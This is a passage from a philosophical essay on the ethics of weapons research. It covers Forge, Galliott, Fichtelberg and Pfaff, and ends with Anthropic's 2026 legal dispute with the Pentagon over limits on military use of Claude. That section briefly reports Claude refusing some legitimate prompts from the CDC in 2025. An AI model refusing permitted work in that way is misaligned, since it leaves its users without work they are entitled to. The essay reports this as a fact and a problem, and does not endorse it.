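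For him, the important difference is between a tank and the design for a tank. The managers of a T-34 factory in 1942 knew which war their tanks would be used in. But a design doesn't wear out, and Soviet forces later used other T-34s to suppress the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Some designs last much longer. Hobbyists still build the onager, a one-armed catapult that the defenders of Syracuse used under Archimedes in 212 BCE.

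This distinction is awkward because the factories could have built nothing without a design, so the defence Forge approves of depended on work he thinks nobody should do. He could answer that people may use something even if it was wrong for someone else to make it. Even so, a country that followed his rule would have to defend itself with old weapons, or with new ones from countries that broke the rule.

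### Whether any weapon is purely defensive

Forge argues that missions can be defensive, but that no weapon can be used only to protect people. If such a weapon existed, J could design it without worrying about who might get hold of it later.

His main example is missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system, soon nicknamed Star Wars, that seemed meant to protect Americans against a Soviet nuclear attack. The Soviets thought it was part of an offensive strategy. If the United States attacked first and destroyed most of their missiles, the shield might stop the few they had left to fire back, so the Americans would have less reason not to attack. Simpler defensive equipment can also help an attacker, because an aggressor always wants to protect his own forces from the response. When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, they used anti-aircraft missiles to protect their advancing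 troops.

Forge makes a similar point about accuracy. If a bridge stands near a hospital, an attacker will prefer a guided bomb whether the aim is to destroy the bridge and spare the hospital or to destroy the hospital. Deterrent weapons can also be put to other uses. American cruise missiles with nuclear warheads helped to deter the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and afterwards the United States rearmed some of them and fired them in the Gulf Wars.

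These examples make it hard to believe that any weapon can only protect, but they do not show that every weapon is equally useful to an aggressor. A government planning an invasion would find long-range bombers much more useful than mines in its own harbours. An engineer who designs harbour mines cannot rule out misuse, but has reason to expect less of it than one who designs bombers.

In *Weapons for pacifism*, the philosopher Adam Henschke draws a lesson nearly opposite to Forge's. He suggests that if designers build values into technology, and war does so much harm, there may be a moral duty to design "pacifist" weapons. He considers nuclear weapons, cyberweapons, military robots and a space defence system like Star Wars. Forge uses Star Wars to show that defence can serve attack, so anyone who wants to design pacifist weapons has to explain what would keep them pacifist under a different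 government.

### How Forge's view hardened

In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge (2004) treated the rule as a professional duty of engineers, but not an absolute one. He said an engineer could design a weapon given a "strong assurance" that the results would serve only as a just means in a just cause, and he thought at the time that a designer could sometimes have enough assurance.

By 2007 Forge wanted to endorse refusing weapons research in all circumstances, but he saw a difficulty. Suppose a nuclear scientist lives in a country that a large nuclear-armed state has branded a rogue. Her country may suffer an invasion or a nuclear strike if it has no nuclear deterrent, but if it has one, its rulers may survive the crisis and later attack their neighbours. In the end Forge allowed weapons research only under an immediate threat of aggression, and with conditions. The scientists would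 have to form a collective, keep the patents on their work, and license it to arms makers until the threat had passed. The makers would then have to destroy any weapons left over. Forge admitted that this might be utopian.

Forge then dropped these exceptions. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), he argued that every attempt to justify weapons research fails. In *The Case Against Weapons Research* (2014), he directed the same argument at what he calls the standard justification, that countries need weapons for defence and deterrence. He accepted that this can justify some wars, but not the design of weapons. By 2019, in *The Morality of Weapons Research*, he held that no circumstances make such work permissible, and in 2021 he told Galliott that all of it should be banned.

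Forge had stopped relying on engineers' professional duties and was appealing to ordinary morality, which applies to everyone. His test for an exception changed much less than his belief that anyone could pass it. The 2007 scheme depended on scientists controlling their designs after the emergency, and he no longer thought they could know enough about the future to justify the work.

Forge also came to think that a just war does not excuse weapons research. On the usual view, a war is just only if the harm it prevents is in proportion to the harm it causes. But a new weapon may do harm in other wars decades later, and nobody can calculate that harm when the designers start work. Forge even says that a country makes a just war unjust by conducting weapons research for it. By that reasoning, Britain's war against Nazi Germany became unjust because engineers were improving radar, whose inventor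 Forge counts among weapons researchers. This conclusion is hard to accept, which gives some reason to suspect a mistake earlier in the argument.

In *The Real Costs of War*, a chapter of the 2018 book, Forge adds a "practical argument" that does not depend on later wars. Designers need their justification at the moment they decide to join a project, and in a war of any length nobody can estimate the costs and benefits by then. It doesn't help if the war turns out well. He grants that people might make good estimates for a few very short wars, fought by coalitions with overwhelming force, but such coalitions do not need new weapons and would have no time to design them. (In the same chapter he argues that states look after their own interests, so designers cannot count on them not to use the weapons for aggression.)

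The most likely mistake in Forge's argument is the amount of assurance he demands. He tells Galliott that someone who provides a new means to harm needs good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm. He then rules out weapons research because no designer can have good reason to believe that a weapon will have *only* justified uses. These are different tests. Suppose that an air-defence missile saves 10,000 people in besieged cities, and that an invader later uses it in a campaign that kills 1,000 people who would otherwise have lived. Not all its uses were justified, but it prevented ten times as much harm as it caused.

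Forge can reply, correctly, that nobody knows these numbers in advance. The dispute is then about what to do without them. A consequentialist acts on the best estimate available. Forge thinks that a designer who does not know must refrain, because the burden of proof falls on whoever provides the means to harm. So if an engineer's estimate is favourable but uncertain, a consequentialist would allow her to take the job and Forge would not.

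### Killing, letting die and side effects

People may die whether an engineer designs a missile or refuses to, so Forge needs a reason to put the burden on the one who designs it rather than the one who refuses. Part of that reason is an old idea in moral philosophy, which a standard example illustrates.

A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy visitor has organs that would suit all five. If the surgeon killed the visitor, one person would die instead of five, yet almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. Most people think it would still be wrong if the five were dying because someone had poisoned them, so that killing the visitor would mean one killing instead of five. If the duty not to kill holds even then, it is a constraint.

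The philosopher Thomas Pogge made a similar point on AskPhilosophers (2009), a website where philosophers answer questions from the public. A scientist had asked how to ensure that research does more good than harm, and Pogge replied that this is not always enough. German and Japanese doctors carried out horrific experiments on prisoners, and the results were apparently so useful that the United States offered immunity to doctors who would share them. Pogge thought that taking part in such experiments is generally wrong even if the benefits outweigh the harms in the long run.

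Forge's rule is looser than such a constraint. He says that harming people can be justified if it prevents at least as much harm, and that condition alone would allow the surgeon to kill the visitor. Forge may have other reasons for protecting the visitor, since he says that every justification must meet this condition but doesn't say that meeting it is always enough. But his case against designers depends mostly on uncertainty. If J knew that her weapon would prevent more harm than it caused over its whole future, his case against her would be much weaker.

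Surgeons who refuse to operate on the visitor let five people die rather than kill one. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that duties not to harm therefore outweigh duties to help. Pogge warns that a fair comparison has to keep the stakes equal, since rescuing a drowning child matters more than not stealing a pencil. A better test compares a person who kills a child to avoid two months in jail with one who fails to save a child for the same reason. The killing seems worse, though neither person acts well.

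An engineer who refuses to design an anti-tank missile may allow an invader's tanks to advance. Forge does not blame such an engineer, because in his moral system people are not blameworthy for failing to prevent harm. The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it does not require a view this strong, since someone can believe that killing is worse than letting die and still blame a person who walks past a drowning child.

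An engineer who accepts is harder to describe. Before the missile kills anyone, a ministry has to order it, a factory has to build it, a commander has to decide to use it and a soldier has to fire it. The engineer enables other people to kill. Enabling can be nearly as bad as killing, as when someone hands a loaded gun to a man who has just announced that he will shoot his neighbour. It can also be innocent, as when a shopkeeper sells kitchen knives to strangers, although a few buyers may stab someone. A weapons designer falls between these cases, knowing that the product is meant to hurt people but not which people it will hurt.

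Forge asks for the same justification from those who provide the means to harm as from those who do the harm. That seems too strict if other people's free choices reduce a designer's responsibility even a little. But those choices do not interrupt J's plans as a stabbing interrupts the shopkeeper's, because J designs the missile so that somebody can choose to fire it.

Philosophers also distinguish harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee. Under the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing something good, if the good is large enough, even though aiming at the same harm would be wrong. For example, a pilot who bombs an arms factory, expecting to kill some people who live nearby, may be acting permissibly, but it would be wrong to bomb those people to frighten the rest of the city.

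This distinction is of limited help to Forge, because it partly excuses Kalashnikov for the very deaths that trouble Forge. Kalashnikov designed his rifle to kill soldiers who attacked the Soviet Union, and those deaths are the easiest to justify. He did not intend anyone to shoot villagers with it half a century later. Forge therefore has to hold designers responsible for more than they intend. He does, and this is reasonable where a designer should have foreseen the harm. Kalashnikov told *The Times* in 2006 that he was distressed to see people use his guns against peaceful people, and that he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented the rifle to protect his country.

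### Kuipers's testimony

The scientist who wrote to AskPhilosophers was thinking about odour sensors that could help to clear land mines or to find "enemies" and blow them up. Forge's rule does little to settle such a case, because it covers research aimed at making a weapon and he mostly leaves dual-use research aside. The American computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers follows a rule that would settle it if the money were military, since he refuses military funding whatever the research is for.

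Kuipers, a Quaker, had been a conscientious objector before his doctorate. In the 1970s he studied how people find their way around and how to program computers to do the same, and DARPA paid for a year of his postdoctoral work. He discovered that the main interest in it came from military agencies that wanted cruise missiles to navigate by themselves. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, recalled on AskPhilosophers that Kuipers said he could not in good conscience continue to take military money. Kuipers was especially worried that the military might one day ask for something against his beliefs, and that if he refused and lost the funding, he would have to dismiss his students and junior researchers. He moved to medical uses of AI, which civilian bodies such as the National Institutes of Health paid for.

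Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, quotes Kuipers as saying that there is certainly "virtuous research" on military money. He still refuses the money because his refusal is a testimony, and "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". Among Quakers, a testimony is a public expression of belief through the way one lives. If he accepted grants for prosthetic limbs but turned down grants for missiles, colleagues would see only a preference for certain research projects. They can understand a complete refusal without knowing the details of each grant.

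This makes Kuipers's rule both broader and more modest than Forge's. It covers harmless research, but it does not imply that a colleague who accepts a grant for such research wrongs anybody. A good military project is therefore not a counterexample to it. A better objection is that nobody notices his testimony, or that it is not worth the research he gives up. Even those objections might not move him, because a Quaker can value bearing witness to peace whether or not anyone listens.

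Quakers can reach different conclusions about military funding. Rapaport mentions another practising Quaker in his department who thought it was fine to take military money for work that was not aimed at killing people. She would rather the military fund her than someone with other ideas. Rapaport decided to refuse military money, and says that he lost some funding but feels comfortable with the choice.

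Such refusals seem to be uncommon, which would make each one easier to notice as testimony. The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War* describes a researcher named Potter whose father had worked on a radar at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The engineers said the radar would map Venus, and it did, but the military later used the technology to steer cruise missiles. Potter would not discuss how a weapon might use his work, for fear of giving someone the idea. When the newspaper asked the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts whether any colleagues in his field refused military money, he answered, "No one immediately comes to mind," though one laureate's memory is weak evidence.

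### Galliott's objections

Jai Galliott, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales who has worked for armed forces, agrees with Forge that designers bear some responsibility when people misuse their weapons, but denies that they should therefore stop designing them. Their debate concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

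Galliott thinks that people with the power to reduce harm have a duty to use it. Engineers could program a weapon to abort a strike when it recognises the Red Cross symbol, and give it the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites to avoid. If these engineers withdraw, less reputable manufacturers may do the work without such safeguards. He also hopes autonomous weapons would make states readier to intervene in humanitarian crises, which they often avoid for fear of losing soldiers.

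Forge replies that designers are not to blame for harm they fail to prevent, and that unintended uses are what make weapons research wrong. His example of the bridge and the hospital suggests a more specific reply. Software that can recognise a Red Cross symbol to avoid it can also recognise one to attack it, so Galliott's proposal depends on who controls the settings. The software could still prevent some careless attacks, because most armies that break the rules of war do so through carelessness at least some of the time.

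Galliott finds Forge's position too demanding because it is all-or-nothing. Large teams design modern weapons, and it would be natural for their members to have different degrees of responsibility. Forge answers that responsibility does not come in degrees but blame does. On his view, a junior programmer could deserve less blame than the head of the project, though both would still have to leave the project.

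Galliott also tries to reduce the argument to absurdity. Cars kill people, and their designers cannot know who will drive them. If designers should refrain whenever they cannot guarantee harmless use, we would have to give up cars and perhaps most other technology. David Resnik had raised a similar objection in his 2014 review of *Designed to Kill* in *Metascience*. Forge answers that designers are always responsible for an artefact's primary purpose but not for every other use. If a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, the truck's designer is not responsible, because its primary purpose is to haul goods. Forge holds that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill.

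That is a good answer to the objection as Galliott puts it, but it shows how much of the argument depends on purpose. Traffic accidents kill more than a million people a year, so the designer of a popular car can be almost certain that some people will die in crashes involving it, while the designer of a nuclear missile may reasonably hope that nobody will ever fire it. Forge objects to the missile and not the car, which is justified only if it matters a great deal that the missile is *for* killing. Galliott thinks that this is "of little moral relevance in the grand picture". Readers who agree with him will probably find Forge's argument unpersuasive from the first step.

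The least convincing of Galliott's objections is that people need to be "tools of the state". He argues that if the public has approved a weapon, it may be wrong for a designer to refuse on their own initiative, and if the public has not, the fault lies with the politicians. Forge had little space in his last reply and did not address this. Publics have supported unjust wars, however, and on Galliott's argument an engineer in such a country would have no reason to refuse anything. Citizens may well owe something to a state that protects them, but Galliott would need to explain why they owe it this much.

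The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus reviewed Forge's books of 2012 and 2019 and found the later one, *The Morality of Weapons Research*, slightly shorter and more accessible, with some subtle revisions. He praised the problem Forge raises more than he agreed with Forge's solution. He concluded that Forge had shown weapons research to be "a formidable challenge for practical ethics", and that how to deal with it "remains to be seen".

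### Invasion, body armour and the police

The rule is hardest to accept when a country is under attack. Forge can allow other countries to send it existing weapons, for the same reason that he approves of the Soviet tank factories. The suppliers know which war they are supplying, and can have good reason to believe that the weapons will prevent more harm than they cause. That belief takes some optimism, since soldiers can lose or sell weapons, but a shipment of 500 missiles is a limited quantity, while a design can be used to make any number.

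Under the 2007 scheme, a Ukrainian engineer could have designed a new drone to stop Russian tanks, provided that the engineers kept control of the design and the makers destroyed any drones left over after the war. The later books rule this out. Forge would argue that other armies, and perhaps criminals, may copy the drone for decades, and that their victims count as much as her neighbours do. He would also say that if she refuses, she is not to blame for what the invaders do.

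The point about future victims is serious, but an engineer in an invaded country knows a good deal about the danger to her neighbours and almost nothing about the later victims, or about how many other people the same design might protect. Forge judged that the Soviet tank factories were clearly right without first working out everything that might follow from a Soviet victory, such as the suppression of Hungary. If he can make that judgement, it is hard to see why the engineer may never make a similar one about a design. His 2007 exception seems more reasonable than the absolute position that replaced it, although his plan for controlling the designs would probably fail once the enemy captured a drone and took it apart.

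Body armour is easier to justify under the rule. The primary purpose of a bulletproof vest is to stop bullets, so it is not a means to harm, and a soldier can fire a rifle without one. By Forge's definitions, designing a vest should not count as weapons research. Yet a vest also protects soldiers who are invading another country, and Forge stresses that aggressors need protection when he discusses missile defence. Unlike an interceptor missile, though, a vest is not itself a weapon, so the rule does not forbid designing one. A designer who worries about helping aggressors should still ask which army is buying the vests.

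Police officers often use a gun without firing it, since the threat alone may stop a violent person. Forge still considers this a derivative purpose, because the threat depends on the gun's ability to kill. A city could justify buying existing guns for its police if it had good reason to expect them to prevent at least as much harm as they cause. But designing a new police gun would break the rule, because people outside the police could copy the design.

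Less lethal weapons are a harder case for Forge's rule. Galliott complains that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but bans it in warfare, so soldiers may have to shoot people they could have driven away. Forge's rule covers every means of harm, including tear gas, which is designed to hurt people though not to kill them. Forge would therefore have to tell chemists not to develop a safer gas, even if police would otherwise use a more dangerous one.

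Galliott also proposes guns that will not fire for an unauthorised user, such as someone who has stolen one from a police officer. This looks like research on an improved weapon, which Forge's definition includes. But Forge objects to new weapons because they create new ways to harm, and a lock on an existing gun does not do that. An engineer could accept everything Forge says about providing the means to harm and still take a job designing only the lock.

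## Duties that permit or require defence research

Someone can believe in duties as firmly as Forge does and still support defence research, because people also have duties to protect one another.

### The duty to defend others

The argument from defence goes like this:

1. People may use force to protect themselves and others from an unjust attack.
2. A state may do this for its citizens, and because it has undertaken to protect them, it must.
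3. A state cannot fight off an attack without weapons, which somebody has to design and make.
4. It must therefore be permissible for somebody to design and make them.

Pfaff (2020) argues in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* that states owe their citizens security, so leaving them vulnerable by neglecting a technology is "its own kind of moral failure". Pfaff adds that a state may not break international norms merely because its adversaries do.

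Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken (2026), in *Defense-related research*, applies the argument to universities. She is an academic at Eindhoven University of Technology and a reservist in the Dutch armed forces. She calls absolute pacifism a wonderful ideal but says it would leave her powerless against life-threatening injustice. Anyone who rejects absolute pacifism accepts that armed forces have a legitimate reason to exist and need the resources to fight. She concludes that they should be able to fund research that meets their needs, as businesses and medicine do, as long as they do not interfere with its scientific content. The comparison with business and medicine is convincing for military funding in general but less so for weapons research, because medical researchers are not trying to find better ways of hurting people.

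The right of defence does not depend on saving more lives than it takes. Suppose 60 militiamen set out to murder the 40 inhabitants of a village. Most people think the villagers may shoot all 60 if nothing less will stop them, even though more people will die than if they give in. The usual explanation is that, by attacking, the militiamen have lost their claim not to be shot. Forge's condition, that a weapon must prevent at least as much harm as it causes, would forbid the villagers to fight unless harm to attackers counts for less.

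Because Forge thinks that designers can't be assured their weapons will be used justly, his rule would leave a country to fight with old designs. But attackers improve their weapons. In Ukraine, each side has kept redesigning its drones because the other has learned to jam them. A country with only old designs would still have a right to defend itself but would soon be unable to do so.

Still, the argument permits only what a state needs for defence, and defence ministries also buy weapons for other purposes. Nor does it oblige any particular researcher to do the work, just as a town's need for surgeons doesn't oblige any particular student to become one.

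### Leaving the work to others

Some people think researchers are obliged, not just permitted, to help with military research. Kenneth Kemp called such research a civic duty in the title of a 1989 paper. The usual argument for such a duty is that if other people carry a burden that benefits you, fairness requires you to carry your share.

Boshuijzen-van Burken points out that researchers benefit a good deal from the armed forces. She believes Dutch academics owe their freedom to choose their subjects and collaborators partly to the armed forces, and that they would have had neither freedom on the other side of the Berlin Wall. She does not say that they must work for the armed forces in return, but that would follow from the fairness argument. A physicist who relies on the army for protection but considers herself too good to work for it seems to be taking advantage of those who do.

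A researcher could answer that she already contributes to defence by paying taxes, and that a physicist should no more have to design missiles than a baker should. This is a good answer when plenty of engineers want the work, but a weaker one when skills are scarce. If a village is flooding and only one resident knows how to repair the pump, the others would not be satisfied if she only paid her share for sandbags. A radar specialist in a country under invasion may be in a similar position, but one in a safe country with many colleagues is not.

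The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to the principle of fairness itself. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to entertain everyone for a day. Someone who enjoyed listening but never agreed to the scheme does not seem to owe them a day's work. Armies also protect people who never asked for protection and cannot decline it. Defenders of the fairness argument reply that safety from invasion is much more important than entertainment, since people need it whatever else they want. That makes it more reasonable to ask people to contribute, though it does not settle what form their contribution should take.

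The fairness argument also cannot show that weapons research is permissible. Nobody has a duty to do a fair share of something wrong, so a researcher who agrees with Forge can ignore the argument. It applies to researchers who think somebody should design the weapons but would rather not do it themselves. Even they may be able to do something else of comparable value. Many countries with conscription have let conscientious objectors do civilian service instead, and a researcher could take a badly paid job in public health.

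### Fichtelberg's tests for arms engineers

A duty to help defend people does not justify every job in the arms industry. In *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, Fichtelberg (2006) tries to identify which jobs are acceptable. He notes that the ethics code of Lockheed Martin, then the world's largest arms manufacturer, covered business practices but not what customers did with the weapons. He argues that engineers cannot excuse their work simply by saying that they are civilians who owe their employer good work. That duty, he says, can give way to a more important one, as it does when an employee exposes wrongdoing, and "following orders" does not excuse a soldier either.

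He gives engineers what he calls second-order responsibility, comparable to that of an accessory to a crime. He holds them responsible for whom they work for and what they design. Unlike Forge, he does not hold the designer of an ordinary weapon responsible when someone uses it against civilians.

The principles of just cause apply to an engineer's choice of employer. An engineer should ask whether a company's work makes war more likely, and whether the company sells to governments that commit aggression. Fichtelberg warns that even defensive technology can make war more likely if it makes leaders feel invincible.

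The principles of just means cover the choice of weapon. Fichtelberg thinks that some weapons are wrong to design because nobody could use them rightly. They are inherently cruel, indiscriminate or, like camouflage that disguises soldiers as children, unchivalrous. He includes biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in this group, but permits research on protection against them. He calls other weapons, such as napalm, flamethrowers and antipersonnel landmines, "morally mixed" because most of their uses are wrong but a few are legitimate.

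Suppose a Finnish company offers an engineer a job designing antipersonnel mines. In January 2026, Finland left the treaty that bans these mines, because it fears Russia. Mines along the Finnish border would be of little use in an attack, so the job looks acceptable if Finland is the only customer. If the company also sells mines to a government that is fighting rebels in farmland, the engineer has a strong reason to turn the job down.

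She must then consider the mines themselves. They can kill for decades after a war, and Fichtelberg quotes campaigners' figures that 30–40% of victims are under 15. But he accepts that mines may be tolerable where civilians cannot go, as in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. He asks whether wrongful uses are common enough to make the designer responsible. By that standard, a mine that reliably goes dead after a few weeks and is meant only for fenced and mapped fields might be acceptable, but a cheap mine that lasts for decades would not. Even in Korea, floods have carried mines out of the border area and into places where civilians found them.

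Fichtelberg admits that the tests do not amount to a clear procedure, but an engineer can use them to work out what she needs to find out before she accepts. Most of this concerns the present, such as who the company's customers are and how long the fuse lasts, so his demands are easier to meet than Forge's, which require knowledge of future wars.

Some of Fichtelberg's legal support is weaker than he suggests. He cites the indictment of the industrialist Gustav Krupp at Nuremberg for joining a plan to wage aggressive war, but Krupp was too ill to stand trial. When American judges later tried his son Alfried and other company directors, they threw out the charges of aggressive war and convicted most of them of plunder or using slave labour. Fichtelberg also relies on the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion to call nuclear weapons intrinsically immoral, but the court could not decide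 whether using them would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. An engineer can still share his view, but she would need a moral argument for it that also answers people who want the weapons only for deterrence.

### Legal review under Article 36

Governments have a legal duty to ask some of the same questions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon.

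Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. If none does, they consider whether soldiers can aim it at military targets, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering or severe and lasting damage to the environment. They look at how armed forces would normally use the weapon, and need not foresee every misuse. The United States never joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires these reviews, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules.

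Boshuijzen-van Burken advises researchers on defence projects to keep Article 36 in mind. This is useful because the duty to review a new weapon's legality begins when the weapon is first studied. An engineer can therefore ask at the first meeting whether a lawyer has reviewed the concept and which uses the lawyer considered. If the lawyers have approved a mine only for fenced fields, for example, she can design it so that aircraft cannot scatter it. She has reason to be cautious if nobody will answer her questions.

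She should not rely on the review alone. It covers the means of war, not the cause, so a lawful rifle passes even if the army that ordered it is about to invade a neighbour. The state that wants the weapon also conducts the review and usually does not have to publish it. The result for the same weapon can also change. Before 2026 a treaty ban would have required Finnish reviewers to reject any antipersonnel mine, but now they could approve one.

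Weapons that contain AI raise a further difficulty because an update can change how they behave after legal review. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (2026), the Dutch think tank HCSS examines a 2026 report by a United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. HCSS concludes that the group's proposals place few direct obligations on manufacturers, and it calls for continuous legal review of modified systems. Engineers would be important to that review because they are often the first to know that an update has changed what the weapon does.

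### Pfaff's conditions for disruptive technology

A weapon can be lawful and still change war for the worse. Pfaff discusses disruptive technologies, which change how armed forces compete. In his view, stealth was not disruptive, because it only improved a quality that aircraft already had. Whether a technology is disruptive depends on who uses it and where, so even cheap and simple equipment can be disruptive.

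Pfaff argues that states should judge such a technology by its moral effect, its necessity and its proportionality. The moral effect covers people's autonomy and well-being, justice and the stability of society. In military ethics, necessity usually means that nothing less harmful would achieve the aim. Proportionality means that the benefit justifies the moral harm.

Islamic State gave its fighters an amphetamine to keep them awake and dull their fear, and Pfaff thinks it helped them defeat larger forces. An army that wanted a safer version would have to ask whether soldiers could refuse it and what it would do to their health. It should also ask whether their families and neighbours would have to live with the effects when the soldiers came home. The drug would be unnecessary if the army could get the same result with more soldiers and shorter shifts. Otherwise, the army would still have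 to decide whether the advantage justified the drug's effects on its own people.

Pfaff's history of the submarine illustrates why states should ask early. Before the First World War, the British foresaw the danger to their large warships, and their precautions worked so well that German submarines sank none of their dreadnoughts. The submarines devastated merchant shipping instead. Britain then tried to have submarine warfare banned, and in 1936 it signed an agreement requiring crews to ensure the safety of the people on a merchant ship before sinking it. The agreement did little to restrain navies that already had submarines and knew what they could do. Germany and the United States both waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War.

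Necessity is the weak point in these conditions, because a government can nearly always name a rival working on the same technology, and the rival can say the same about it. Pfaff himself warns that if necessity overrides moral commitments, the rules that restrain states break down and war becomes more likely. But the officials who judge necessity are often the ones who want the technology. A researcher can at least ask them which less disruptive alternatives they considered.

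### Taking part on conditions

A researcher or company can supply a technology but forbid certain uses of it, rather than accept or refuse the whole job. The AI company Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which led to a major legal dispute in 2026.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

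In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that permitted "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In emails to the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. This objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough, whereas the one to surveillance might become stronger, because a more capable model could watch more people. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values, which is closer to a constraint.

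Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should have the authority to rule out these uses than about the uses themselves.

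Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, or to designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as indispensable and the second as a danger. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company.

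Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It set aside the designation under one law but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion of Claude under the other law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought that the company's good intentions made no difference because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

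On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

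### Whether the supplier can see and stop the use

The main objection to such conditions is that they bind only if the supplier can see what the customer is doing and stop it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and that the company could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The military version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the system that produces them cannot block anything. An official could therefore have used Claude to watch Americans without the company finding out.

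Contracts can restrain people even if the supplier can't see how its product is used. Military lawyers and contractors can see what their colleagues are doing, and a written prohibition gives them grounds to object or to report a breach. The Pentagon's efforts to remove the two restrictions suggest that it expected them to make some difference, though it may have objected only on principle to a vendor setting terms. But a prohibition works this way only if an insider is willing to speak up, which is difficult on a secret programme.

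A supplier can also build the limit into the product, for instance by training a model to refuse certain tasks. That would address the objection directly, but it gives the customer a new reason to distrust the supplier. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. Joel Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, similarly argues that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The worry is reasonable, because a refusal in battle could lead to deaths. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, though the court found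 no sign of malice and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

If suppliers cannot enforce a condition, therefore, critics will call it empty, and if they can, the customer may call it a threat. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, suggested a way out of this dilemma by distinguishing between a supplier who secretly sabotages a product and one who openly states what it may not do. She thought that Congress had aimed the law at sabotage, not at "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Her distinction seems ethically right, whatever the law turns out to be, because a customer who knows the limits can test the product, plan around them or buy something else. Stating the limits openly does not help a commander who discovers during an operation that the model refuses more than the supplier intended.

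Conditions may also affect how much responsibility a supplier bears, even if they fail to prevent the prohibited use. If a chemist sells a solvent on condition that nobody makes nerve gas with it, and her customer lies to her, she is less to blame than a chemist who sells it for any purpose. But this is true only if she had good reason to trust the customer. If she expected the customer to break the promise, asking for it hardly reduces her responsibility.

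Finally, a supplier can stop supplying. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The option to stop gives a supplier power if the customer needs updates, as with AI models, but using it can be expensive. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. A landmine designer has no such power after handing over the drawings, and neither does a university group after delivering its final report. For them, the time to set conditions is before the work starts, when they can still choose the customer and the design. Researchers don't have that choice if a civil clause already limits their university to peaceful research.

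## The realist case from order and stability

Researchers who set conditions on their work still have to choose which governments to work for. Political realists can give a reason to help even a state whose government is far from admirable. If the state's strength prevents a major war, a scientist who adds to that strength may do more for peace than one who refuses.

### The steps of the argument

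Sprott's defence of American power, in the debate among category theorists, was a short version of this argument. A fuller version goes like this:

1. States have no ruler above them to protect them from one another.
2. A weak state therefore invites attack.
3. Major war is rarer when the distribution of power is stable, either because rivals balance each other or because one state is dominant.
4. Better weapons help to keep the distribution stable, and scientists supply them.
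5. Preventing major war is important enough to justify the harm these weapons do.
6. People who can help to prevent major war may do so, and perhaps should.
7. A scientist who strengthens the right state therefore acts well.

The first four steps are empirical claims that historians and political scientists can test, and they disagree about most of them. Steps 5 and 6 are moral claims, which evidence about how states behave can't establish on its own. The word "right" in the conclusion combines both kinds of claim, that the state's strength would keep the peace and that this peace is worth keeping.

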